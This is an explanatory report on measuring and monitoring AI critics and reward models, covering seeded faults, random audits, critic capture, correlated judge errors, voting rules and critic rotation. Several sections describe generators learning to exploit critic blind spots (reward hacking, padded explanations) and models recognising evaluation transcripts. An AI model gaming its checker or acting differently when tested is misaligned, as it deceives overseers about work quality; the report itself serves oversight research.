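To claim with 95% confidence that *m* is below 5%, the operator needs at least 59 seeds, and the critic must catch them all. A critic that misses 5% of seeds would do so only 4.8% of the time. If the critic misses one seed, the operator needs at least 93 in total, and if it misses two, 124. To claim a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence, the operator needs at least 299 seeds with no misses.

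This standard is hard to meet, since even a critic that misses only 2% of faults has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. Exposing a bad critic takes far fewer seeded faults. A critic that misses half of all faults will miss at least one of five seeded faults 97% of the time.

Most of the effort goes into making planted faults that resemble natural mistakes. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults, most of them mistakes by other AI models, but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. An operator who tested with the artificial faults would have put the miss rate at 1.8% instead of 5.6%. An artificial fault often changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is part of code it generated to look right.

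Seeds also need checking. Six of the 120 "faulty" designs in the original collection worked correctly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

Each design with a planted fault should be paired with a correct version, because a critic that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every fault. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faults but rejected 59% of the correct designs. It also helps to check whether the critic named the planted fault. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

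A critic's measured miss rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI explanations of moral judgments about images. In repeated tests on a fixed set, a model caught 100% of contradictions, 95.6% of invented details and 28.4% of omissions. With equal numbers of each, its miss rate would be 25%. But omissions were the most common natural error, at roughly 56% to 68% depending on the model that wrote the explanation. If omissions made up 60% of the planted errors and the other two types 20% each, the miss rate would be 44%.

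The critic must also receive its normal instructions during the test. Park and colleagues raised the catch rate for omissions from 31% to 79% by listing the possible error types in the prompt, with no increase in false rejections. A seeded test with that prompt would be a poor measure of a gate that uses a generic one.

### Critics that recognise the test

A critic may treat a seed differently if it can tell that the seed is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The probability that a model scored a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Newer models from each company did better. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the result doesn't show that critics make it unprompted or act on it.

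The model that wrote a transcript also affected how test-like it looked. Seeds written by a different model than the usual generator could therefore stand out even if their faults are realistic. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a test can remain representative if its tasks match those in real use, because any suspicion they raise would also arise in real use. An operator can do this by planting faults in recent work from the real queue and keeping the work's usual format. A separate model can then try to pick out the seeds.

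Airports also need to detect when human screeners are failing. Their threat image projection systems insert stored pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and the screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did better on the projected images found more of the real items, so the tests measured a relevant skill. But the screeners detected a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones.

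Some of the images are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from another sample. Of these images, 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Test images can also become too easy over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the number of images needed to compare screeners reliably rose from 93 to 189 as average scores increased. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. Operators of AI critics should also retire seeds that every critic catches, but keep a fixed core so results stay comparable.

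### Re-reviewing accepted work

Seeded errors test a critic only on faults that somebody thought to plant, but random re-review can find others. An operator draws a random sample of the work the critic approved and has a qualified person check it without seeing the critic's comments. The share of the sample found to be wrong is an estimate of the share of all approved work that is wrong.

If that share is 6%, as with the lax critic described earlier, 50 checks find at least one error with probability

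1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%.

If an operator checks 50 randomly chosen outputs that the critic approved and finds no errors, the error rate among approved outputs could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper limit). The operator also can't calculate the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the critic approves, from approved outputs alone, because that requires knowing how many wrong outputs the critic rejected. The operator can estimate that number by checking a smaller random sample of rejected outputs, which also shows how often the critic rejects correct ones.

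Human review mainly requires skilled time, and its main weakness is that reviewers miss errors. People in the study by Park and colleagues noticed only 39% of omissions. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, a true error rate of 6% looks like 2.4%, and the chance of finding any error in 50 checks falls to about 70%. Participants also flagged errors in 50% of explanations written in a hedged tone but only 41% of those written confidently, so a reviewer should judge the work before reading the generator's defence of it.

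Operators can check risky work more often without distorting their estimate of how many approvals are wrong, as long as they know each item's chance of selection. Suppose a critic approves 900 routine changes and 100 changes to permissions in a month. People re-review 3% of the routine changes and find one error, and re-review 25% of the permission changes and find three. Each error found in a routine change represents about 33 wrong changes, and each error found in a permission change represents four. The estimate is therefore about 45 wrong changes in 1,000, or 4.5%. Dividing the four errors by the 52 checks would give 7.7%. Every item needs some chance of selection, or the estimate won't cover the part left out.

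*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) evaluated four partly simulated agents with a critic whose error rates depended on which agent's work it judged. Correcting all four agents' results with the same error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. The paper recommends human audits as the default when there is a budget for them.

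An operator who keeps checking the results and plans to stop auditing as soon as they look good needs a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous monitoring. In the same study's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, recalculated after every item up to 3,000, contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Confidence sequences did so in 99.5%.

Targeted re-review is better for finding individual errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used a small classifier to read a model's internal signals and choose 5% of answers for review. Compared with choosing by the judge's own score, this reduced the share of wrong answers among the unreviewed 95% by 0.38 to 2.01 percentage points. But a targeted sample isn't representative of all accepted work, so some random checks are still necessary.

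### When acceptance rises but quality doesn't

Detecting critic capture requires repeatedly measuring the generator as well as the critic. The operator keeps a set of tasks with answers or tests that neither model has seen. After each round of training or change to the instructions, the generator attempts these tasks, and the operator records the critic's acceptance rate and the true success rate. A warning sign of capture is that the acceptance rate rises while the true success rate stays flat or falls, as in the experiments by Zhou and Wang.

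The acceptance formula gives a rough estimate of how much true success should improve when acceptance rises. If 1 − *r* − *m* is 0.5, a 10-point rise in acceptance should come with a 20-point rise in true success. If true success rises much less than that, the critic's error rates have changed, and the earlier test on wrong work from an unrelated generator can help show whether capture is the cause.

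A test can also show no change because it is too small. With 200 problems, as in Wang's experiment, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a real gain of five points.

A perfect score is a warning too, as it was for the agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that read stored answers.

Many kinds of work have no single correct answer, so people must provide the held-out check. They can compare outputs from before and after training on the same requests, in random order and without knowing which is which. If people prefer the new output in about half of 100 pairs while the critic's acceptance rate has risen by 20 points, the operator should treat the mismatch as the same alarm. Later outcomes, such as complaints or reverted code, also help but arrive slowly. Another AI model is a weaker substitute for human judges, because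 training can produce work that misleads both models.

Keeping the test fresh and private takes the most work. If developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it, they gradually fit the system to the test. Even a private test can detect only the failures it was designed to measure.

### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Another test can be run without knowing the correct answers. The operator submits the same work twice, changing only a feature irrelevant to quality, such as variable names, formatting or the stated author. If the verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong. So if a fraction *f* of the pairs get different verdicts, the critic's error rate across both versions is at least *f*/2.

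Mahmud showed models a correct and a faulty hardware design together, then swapped their order. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs, mostly in favour of the design shown first. One of the two choices was wrong each time it changed, so at least 20 of its 228 choices, or 9%, were wrong.

The test requires little beyond extra calls to the model. As when comparing critic versions, the operator also has to rerun the critic on unchanged work to see how much its verdicts vary by chance. The test can't detect a critic that is consistently wrong. A critic that approves everything, for example, passes because its verdict never changes.

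### Whether critiques improve the work

Recording what happens after each critique can expose reviews that have no effect. The record should link each reported fault to the next version of the work and to the result of a later independent check. If the critic often approves rejected changes when they are resubmitted without a relevant edit, it is probably being swayed by repetition.

The record also needs to show whether the check worked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) classifies an agent's checks by whether they expose an error, support a pass or produce no usable result. A test command that crashes before running any tests belongs in the last category, even if the agent then reports success.

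A critique isn't necessarily useful just because a model acts on it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise answers that needed to meet certain constraints. The original answers met 84% of them. This fell to 70% when the model followed reports from a critic that couldn't see the task. It rose to 87% when the model was only told to revise, and to 90% when it was given an exact list of the failures. The critic did nearly as much damage when it saw the user's request but not the constraints, which can happen in practice if the constraints are in a hidden system prompt.

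A count of accepted suggestions would have made that critic look influential. The operator needs to run the independent check before and after the revision, at least on a sample, and compare the result with revisions made without the critic's comments. This requires extra attempts, and it can't reveal faults the critic never critiqued.

### Which loophole will training find?

All of these tests detect a failure that already exists. Two studies from November 2026 tried to predict what training would do before it started.

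Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a critic's mistakes a generator would exploit first. Their critics checked answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer, but sometimes approved responses with no real content. For each of 14 patterns of such responses, they measured how often the generator produced it and how often the critic approved it, then multiplied the two to get the pattern's exposure.

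For example, suppose each training step uses 256 responses. If a pattern appears in 2% of them and the critic approves it 60% of the time, it receives about three rewards per step. If another appears in 0.3% and the critic approves it 90% of the time, it receives about 0.7. Training has more rewarded examples of the first pattern to reinforce, even though the critic is worse at rejecting the second.

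The generator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers added them to its earlier training examples in varying amounts. They then did 36 main runs with seven critics. The generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest approval rate in six, and the highest starting frequency in only two.

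Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance:

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 3 of 4 |
| Only two patterns added, in smaller amounts | 6 of 6 |

In the failed prediction, the critic approved 30% of outputs with the expected pattern, barely more than the 26% it approved overall, so training gave that pattern little advantage. Exposure also didn't predict what happened after the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by the end of training.

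Higher accuracy didn't make a critic safer. One that was 97.9% accurate on the generator's ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one that was 93.3% accurate was exploited in only one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false approval was often the only reward in its group and therefore had more influence on training.

The method is promising for a critic with a known list of weaknesses, but it can't predict a pattern nobody has listed. The unaltered generator showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the study provides little evidence of how often such patterns emerge naturally. *SimHack* (2026) found that the initial rate of exploitation doesn't determine when exploitation becomes common, because other parts of the training setup matter too. Wang's earlier blind forecast was inconclusive.

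### What kind of damage will a checker cause?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) began with a checker that made no mistakes. A generator had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policies covered 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features of a request determined the decision.

The researchers weakened the checker in seven ways. One version checked only the final decision, and another checked whether the cited features were enough to determine it. A third rewarded the generator for citing the real reasons but didn't penalise extra ones. The other four misread features at random, treated similar features as the same, used an outdated policy, or relied on a language model to read the explanation.

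Before training, the researchers measured each version's selection error, the probability that it would prefer the worse of two explanations. They also checked whether it generally scored explanations too high or too low. A short trial showed how often all the responses got the same reward, since identical rewards provide no training signal.

The generator's true score was 0.73 before this training. Two numbers in a row are separate runs:

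| Checker | Selection error | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 | Improved |
| Treated similar features as the same | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 | Little harm |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 | Weakened training |
| No penalty for extra reasons | 0.13 | 0.69 | Padded explanations |
| Checked whether the reasons were enough | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 | Padded explanations |
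| Checked only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 | Learning mostly stopped |

The direction of the error helped explain the result. The reader that misread at random and the reader that ignored extra reasons had similar selection errors, but only the second let the generator easily raise its score by listing unnecessary features. The language model reader ranked explanations fairly well and scored them slightly too low. Training with it produced a score of 0.87, about the same as training with the exact checker.

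The broad pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model family. The checker that tested whether the reasons were enough did some damage in all ten new runs, though the damage was clear in only seven. The size of the damage was unpredictable. The checker had lowered the generator's score by about 0.22 points in the original experiment but lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

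The prediction that one checker would be harmless also failed. In the second run, the checker that treated similar features as the same caused a loss of 0.065 points, just above the researchers' limit of 0.05. When they repeated the run with decisions alone, this checker did as much damage as the checker that encouraged padding, despite giving the generator little to learn from.

A developer without an exact checker can estimate selection error by inserting faults into correct outputs and counting how often the critic scores the faulty version above the original. This makes the audit practical for ordinary critics, but the estimate applies only to faults like the ones inserted. It still gives a rough forecast that is useful for deciding which training runs to watch closely.

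Signals during training may also warn of a failing critic. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), an index based on direct tests of the model crossed its warning level about 40 steps before sustained exploitation. The paper calls that level descriptive, so new runs would need to confirm the lead time.

### A monitoring plan for a code-review gate

Suppose an AI critic reviews 1,000 code changes a week and can approve them without a person. Measurements in the first month suggest that 95% of the changes are good, the false-rejection rate is 4% and the miss rate is 20%. The critic would then approve 922 changes a week, about 10 of them wrong, and reject 78. The operator could use these checks:

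| Check | Normal result | Alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing verdicts, all changes | Fewer than 5 a week | More than 10 | Hold the unreviewed changes and repair the software |
| 25 seeded faults a week | About 5 missed | 10 or more missed | Send similar changes to people and test the previous critic on the same seeds |
| 25 correct twins a week | About 1 rejected | 4 or more rejected | Let people review disputed rejections and check recent prompt changes |
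| 50 random approvals a week | About 1 error every two weeks | 3 or more errors in a week | Suspend automatic approval, search past approvals for the same faults and add them to the seeds |
| 200 held-out tasks after each generator update | 73% approved, 70% correct | Approval up at least 10 points, correctness up less than 5 | Restore the previous generator and stop tuning it on the critic's verdicts |
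| 100 old changes a month, with irrelevant edits | About as many changed verdicts as in unchanged reruns | At least 10 more | Hide the irrelevant feature from the critic and repeat the test |
| Record of rejected changes | About 2 a week approved later without a relevant edit | 8 or more | Send resubmissions to a person |

The alarms for seeds, correct twins and random approvals would each go off by chance about once a year. The other limits are starting points, which the operator should adjust after a few months of normal results. Changing a limit after seeing an alarm would defeat the limit's purpose.

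If the miss rate on all faults rose to 50%, the seeds would trigger their alarm in about 88% of weeks. Random re-review would do so in only about 15%, because most changes are good and errors would still make up less than 3% of approvals. But if the critic began to miss a kind of fault absent from the seeds, only re-review might detect it. With 6% of approvals wrong, re-review would trigger its alarm in 58% of weeks, and the chance of at least one alarm in three weeks would be about 93%. If re-review triggers an alarm while the seed results look normal, that is a reason to replace the seeds as well as investigate the critic.

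Re-reviewing 50 approvals a week takes about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. A smaller team could check ten a week and apply the same three-error limit to each five-week total, but it would find a failure later.

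## Does adding or rotating critics remove the weak point?

Suppose three critics each miss 30% of errors, and work passes only if all three approve it. If their misses are independent, the panel misses 0.3³ = 2.7% of errors. If they all miss the same errors, the panel still misses 30%, and the two extra critics add expense without catching anything more. Real panels fall between these two cases.

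### Effective votes

To measure how much critics' mistakes overlap, write 1 for each item a critic judges wrongly and 0 for each item it judges correctly. Let *c* be the average correlation between two critics' lists, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. A panel of *n* critics then carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. This is its number of effective votes, and the formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Averaging removes independent errors but not the part that the critics share. With *c* at 0.4, nine critics are worth about 2.1 votes, and no number of such critics would be worth more than 1/*c*, or 2.5.

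Effective votes describe the average of the verdicts, not the chance that every critic misses the same error. For that, a simple model helps. Suppose the critics act as one on a share *c* of the errors and independently on the rest. With *c* at 0.4, the three critics would all miss

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2.7% = 13.6%

of errors, five times the independent figure. The ratio is worse for better critics. If each misses only 10% of errors, all three miss 4.1% instead of 0.1%, about 41 times as many.

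### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

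The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on three other datasets, one of which involved choosing the better of two AI answers. The best single model beat the panel on all three by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but an operator would need labelled examples to identify that model. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent.

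Using different companies' models barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Even unanimous verdicts on the sentence pairs were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may be defensible answers that narrowly lost the vote among the 100 people, which would exaggerate the correlation. But when Kohli looked only at sentence pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth 2.67 votes.

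Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of stronger critics may therefore miss fewer errors, but the errors one critic does miss may be more likely to get past the others too.

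The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It can't be used as *c* in the formula, because *c* also depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. For example, a critic might solve each problem itself and approve only matching answers. If it is wrong on half the questions the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, its miss rate is 30%.

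Zhou and Lin (2026) measured shared misses directly in *JuryProbe*. They altered a number or a name in some factual claims and had three small models judge each claim, altered or not. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. With altered numbers, all three models approved the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. With altered names, they did so 18.1 times as often. The ratio may be so much higher for names because each model missed fewer of them, as in the arithmetic above.

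A common safeguard is to send work to a person when critics disagree, but this can't catch an error that all of them approve. Giving the critics better information can help catch such errors. When the same three models also received a trusted source text, they never all approved a false claim. With texts found by an ordinary search, the panel approved fewer false claims than without a source, but also fewer true ones.

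A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 critics, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but its majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time and beat every individual critic. Three different models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

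The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because experts decided only the cases in which the panel contradicted the original label. They also checked 400 of the other cases and found no errors among the 100 that had unanimous verdicts, though a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of up to 3%. The panel probably did better than Kohli's partly because each critic could check the label against the product's text.

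Agreement between models is less informative on more subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. For how natural the language was, the correlation was 0.36 both between two models and between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. For whether the answer met the task's requirements, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Combining more models moved the scores closer to the models' consensus but not to the human raters'.

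### A second review from a different model

A reviewer that lists faults can help by finding ones that another reviewer missed, even if neither is especially accurate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song collected 900 reviews under ten conditions, from Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

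In the main comparison, the reviewers saw only the finished work, in a new conversation. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%).

The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, was no better than Claude even though it came from another company.

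The reviewers' mistakes also overlapped. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors. If their findings had been independent, they would have shared only about 24 and together found 64% of the errors.

The records for Claude are less reliable than those for the other models. They contain no raw model output, and the records that remain after exclusions are unverified. Song excluded 14 failed calls and one run under another condition, in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The number of errors found in three runs was 56, 37 and 29, and the headline comparison uses the run with 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

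The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4 as well. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The totals also leave out false alarms. Fewer than a third of either reviewer's findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real faults, but a gate that acted on every finding would probably reject a lot of good work.

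### Choosing a voting rule

The effect of a panel depends heavily on how it combines its verdicts. Suppose three critics each miss 30% of wrong work and reject 5% of good work. Using the simple model of shared errors from above:

| Work passes if | Miss rate, *c* = 0 | Miss rate, *c* = 0.4 | False-rejection rate, *c* = 0 | False-rejection rate, *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 2.7% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
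| At least two approve | 21.6% | 25.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| At least one approves | 65.7% | 51.4% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With correlated errors, a majority vote lowers the miss rate only from 30% to 25%. It mainly reduces false rejections, so it is a poor choice when wrong approvals do the most harm. Requiring unanimous approval catches far more errors but rejects more good work. The minority veto in *Beyond Consensus* is a compromise between the two.

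*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls the strictest rule pessimistic voting and the most lenient one optimistic voting, and applies both to 16 verdicts on each solution. Under pessimistic voting, which requires every verdict to accept, only 44% of good solutions would pass if each verdict independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a good solution. Requiring unanimity also fails if one critic stops returning verdicts, as in the proof search described earlier.

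A majority can also overrule the only critic that is right. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three models judged claims for which the evidence conflicted, and the models could report the conflict instead of taking a side. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly took a side, one model had correctly reported the conflict but was outvoted by the other two. A panel that reports a conflict whenever any of its models does would avoid this mistake, but a single model could then cause a false alarm.

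A different kind of check can lose most of its value when it is added as just one more vote. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split 4 to 3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. Replacing a vote on the majority side in those cases raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, still below the 87.6% achieved by using the tests alone.

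A single vote could not correct 370 of the panel's 569 errors, because their margins were too wide. In a version of the experiment that replaced a randomly chosen vote, accuracy also rose but the number of effective votes hardly changed, so that number is a poor guide to whether a new check is worth adding. The tests had an advantage because the correct labels came from a larger set of tests that included them, so a failed test always meant that the program was wrong. A check like that should be able to reject work regardless of the models' votes.

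### Regenerating until enough critics approve

In September 2026, Watts and Sokol combined voting with a retry loop in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. Several copies of one critic vote on each output, and if too few approve, the generator writes a new output. They prove that, under certain conditions, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator does more checking.

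The tests covered two narrow tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered a mathematics question and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer 62 times out of 100. Copies of the same model, acting as critics, approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. When at least four of six critics had to approve, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other task, an older model had to keep a password secret, and the method cut the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%.

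These are large improvements. Watts and Sokol also estimate that spending 109 to 160 times the original cost would reduce failures to one in a trillion, but this estimate is an extrapolation that depends on two assumptions.

The proof assumes that the votes on any given output are independent and that each has the same chance of approval. This is reasonable for copies of a model that generate text partly at random, even if they share blind spots. But the proof also assumes that the output most likely to be approved is safe, and a shared blind spot can make that false.

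Suppose 90% of a generator's outputs are good, and each critic approves them 90% of the time. Another 9% contain ordinary errors, which each critic approves 20% of the time. The last 1% contain an error in the critics' blind spot, which each critic approves 95% of the time. If a large panel requires 80% approval, it will reject nearly all the ordinary errors, but about 1.1% of accepted outputs will still be wrong, however many votes the operator adds. If it requires 93% approval, it will also reject nearly all the good outputs, so almost everything it accepts will be wrong. More votes give a better estimate of how often the critics approve an output, but they don't show whether the critics are right.

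Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the second assumption. It held in their tests, but they estimated critics' approval rates for only 100 outputs on the first task and 50 on the second, with one prompt per task. A failure that occurs in 1% of outputs would be missing from about 37% of samples of 100. The method is useful against errors that the critic usually recognises, but samples of this size can't support a claim of one failure in a trillion.

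### Ensembles of reward models

In training, a group of critics that score the same output is called a reward-model ensemble. Thomas Coste and colleagues popularised ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They recommended combining the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest one as the reward. An output that exploits a quirk in one critic then gets a low reward unless the others also score it highly. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

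Later work tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces the separate models with one network that has several outputs, each trained to score answers, and uses the lowest score. Because the outputs share most of the network, they may also make the same mistakes.

It is too optimistic to assume, as a general rule, that an exploit that fools one reward model will rarely fool several. In the experiment described earlier, training against the unanimous verdict of three model families made that panel miss more errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends using three to five reward models on the basis of that assumption.

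In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the alternative of retraining the critic as the generator changes. In each of four rounds, a larger model compared new answers from the current generator, in place of people. They trained a new critic on these comparisons, then trained the generator against it. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvements got smaller after the third, and some overoptimization remained.

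The most reliable approach was to train each new critic on all the comparisons so far and restart the generator from its original version. Further training often failed to repair a generator that had already overoptimised. Averaging all the critics' scores was no better than using the latest critic alone, although ensembles became more competitive when the critics were larger.

### Rotating critics

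Rotation means using one critic at a time and switching between them. If three critics miss 20%, 30% and 40% of errors, picking one at random for each piece of work gives an average miss rate of 30%. Always using the best critic would lower that to 20%, but the operator would need to know which one it was. Under rotation, each piece of work still depends on a single critic's review.

Choosing a critic at random for each code change makes a repeated mistake less likely to get through every time. Suppose a generator makes the same mistake in ten changes, and only one of the three critics can recognise it. An operator who picks one critic at random and keeps it has a two-in-three chance of missing all ten. If the operator picks again for each change, that chance falls to (2/3)^10, or under 2%. The average number of catches is the same, but a single catch may be enough, because the operator can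 then search past approvals for the same mistake.

Random assignment also makes critics easier to compare, because each gets a similar mix of work. A large difference in acceptance rates must then come from the critics. Such differences are likely, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model affected verdicts more than the prompt or the amount of reasoning did. Someone still has to check a sample to learn which critic is right.

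Rotation can weaken a gate if the generator can resubmit rejected work without fixing it, because each new critic gives the same error another chance to pass. If three critics each independently miss 30% of errors, at least one of them will approve a given error 65.7% of the time (last row of the table). Sending resubmitted work back to the critic that rejected it avoids this problem.

Rotating critics during training could make one critic's quirks harder to exploit, because a trick that works on only one of three critics is rewarded about a third as often. A quirk of one critic might then behave more like a random error, which usually only slows learning, as Gupta and Joshi note. Rotation would not help with quirks that all the critics share, and these can be common. The generator that Liu and colleagues trained to satisfy one critic also misled judges not used in its training.

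No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of rotation on training. A direct test would train identical generators, some against a fixed critic from a pool and others against random draws from the same pool, then compare the generators' true quality. Wolf and colleagues changed the critic between rounds, but each new critic also learned from new comparisons, which could explain the improvement. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, includes an option to pick the judge's prompt at random on each call so that the generator can't adapt to one wording. The judge is still the same model, so any blind spot that doesn't depend on the prompt remains.

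The clearest controlled comparison of rotation concerns benchmark scores. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer 80 questions and judge all the answers. They then compared ways of spending five judgements per question on each model, and recorded how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| How the five judgements were used | Different model ranked first |
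|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on a single answer | 27% |
| Judges taking turns on different answers | 20% |

Having the five judges take turns worked best because it gave each judge's leniency equal weight and covered more answers than having all five judge each answer. But Zhu and colleagues used the five judges' average as the standard, so the experiment could not detect a bias that all five shared.

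## Who checks the critic?

An operator who doesn't trust a critic can have a second model check it. But then the pipeline depends on the second model, and adding a third to check the second creates the same problem again. A second critic can still be useful, but some errors may get past every critic, and adding more critics doesn't reveal how many.

One common way to check a critic is meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults it reports exist and justify its verdict. This is easier than reviewing work from scratch, because the checker knows where to look. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measured the difference with gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematical proofs. On a scale where guessing would score 0.5, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one stated fault at a time.

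Suppose a critic misses 30% of wrong work and rejects 20% of good work. A second critic reviews only the rejections, upholding 95% of the correct ones and 25% of the mistaken ones:

| | Miss rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | 30% | 20% |
| First critic, rejections checked | 33.5% | 5% |
| More suspicious first critic alone | 15% | 40% |
| More suspicious first critic, rejections checked | 19% | 10% |

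The second critic reviews only work the first one rejected, so it can't catch anything the first one missed, and it adds a few misses by overturning correct rejections. But it removes so many false rejections that the operator can use a stricter first critic. Both error rates are lower in the last row than in the first.

*One-Sided Verification* introduces OSVERIFY, a system in which one model looks for possible faults in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it, and a second stage judges each reported fault 16 times. With false rejections held to 5%, OSVERIFY caught 58% of the wrong research-level proofs, while taking 16 votes on each whole proof caught 36%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers set the cut-offs on the same proofs they used for the test.

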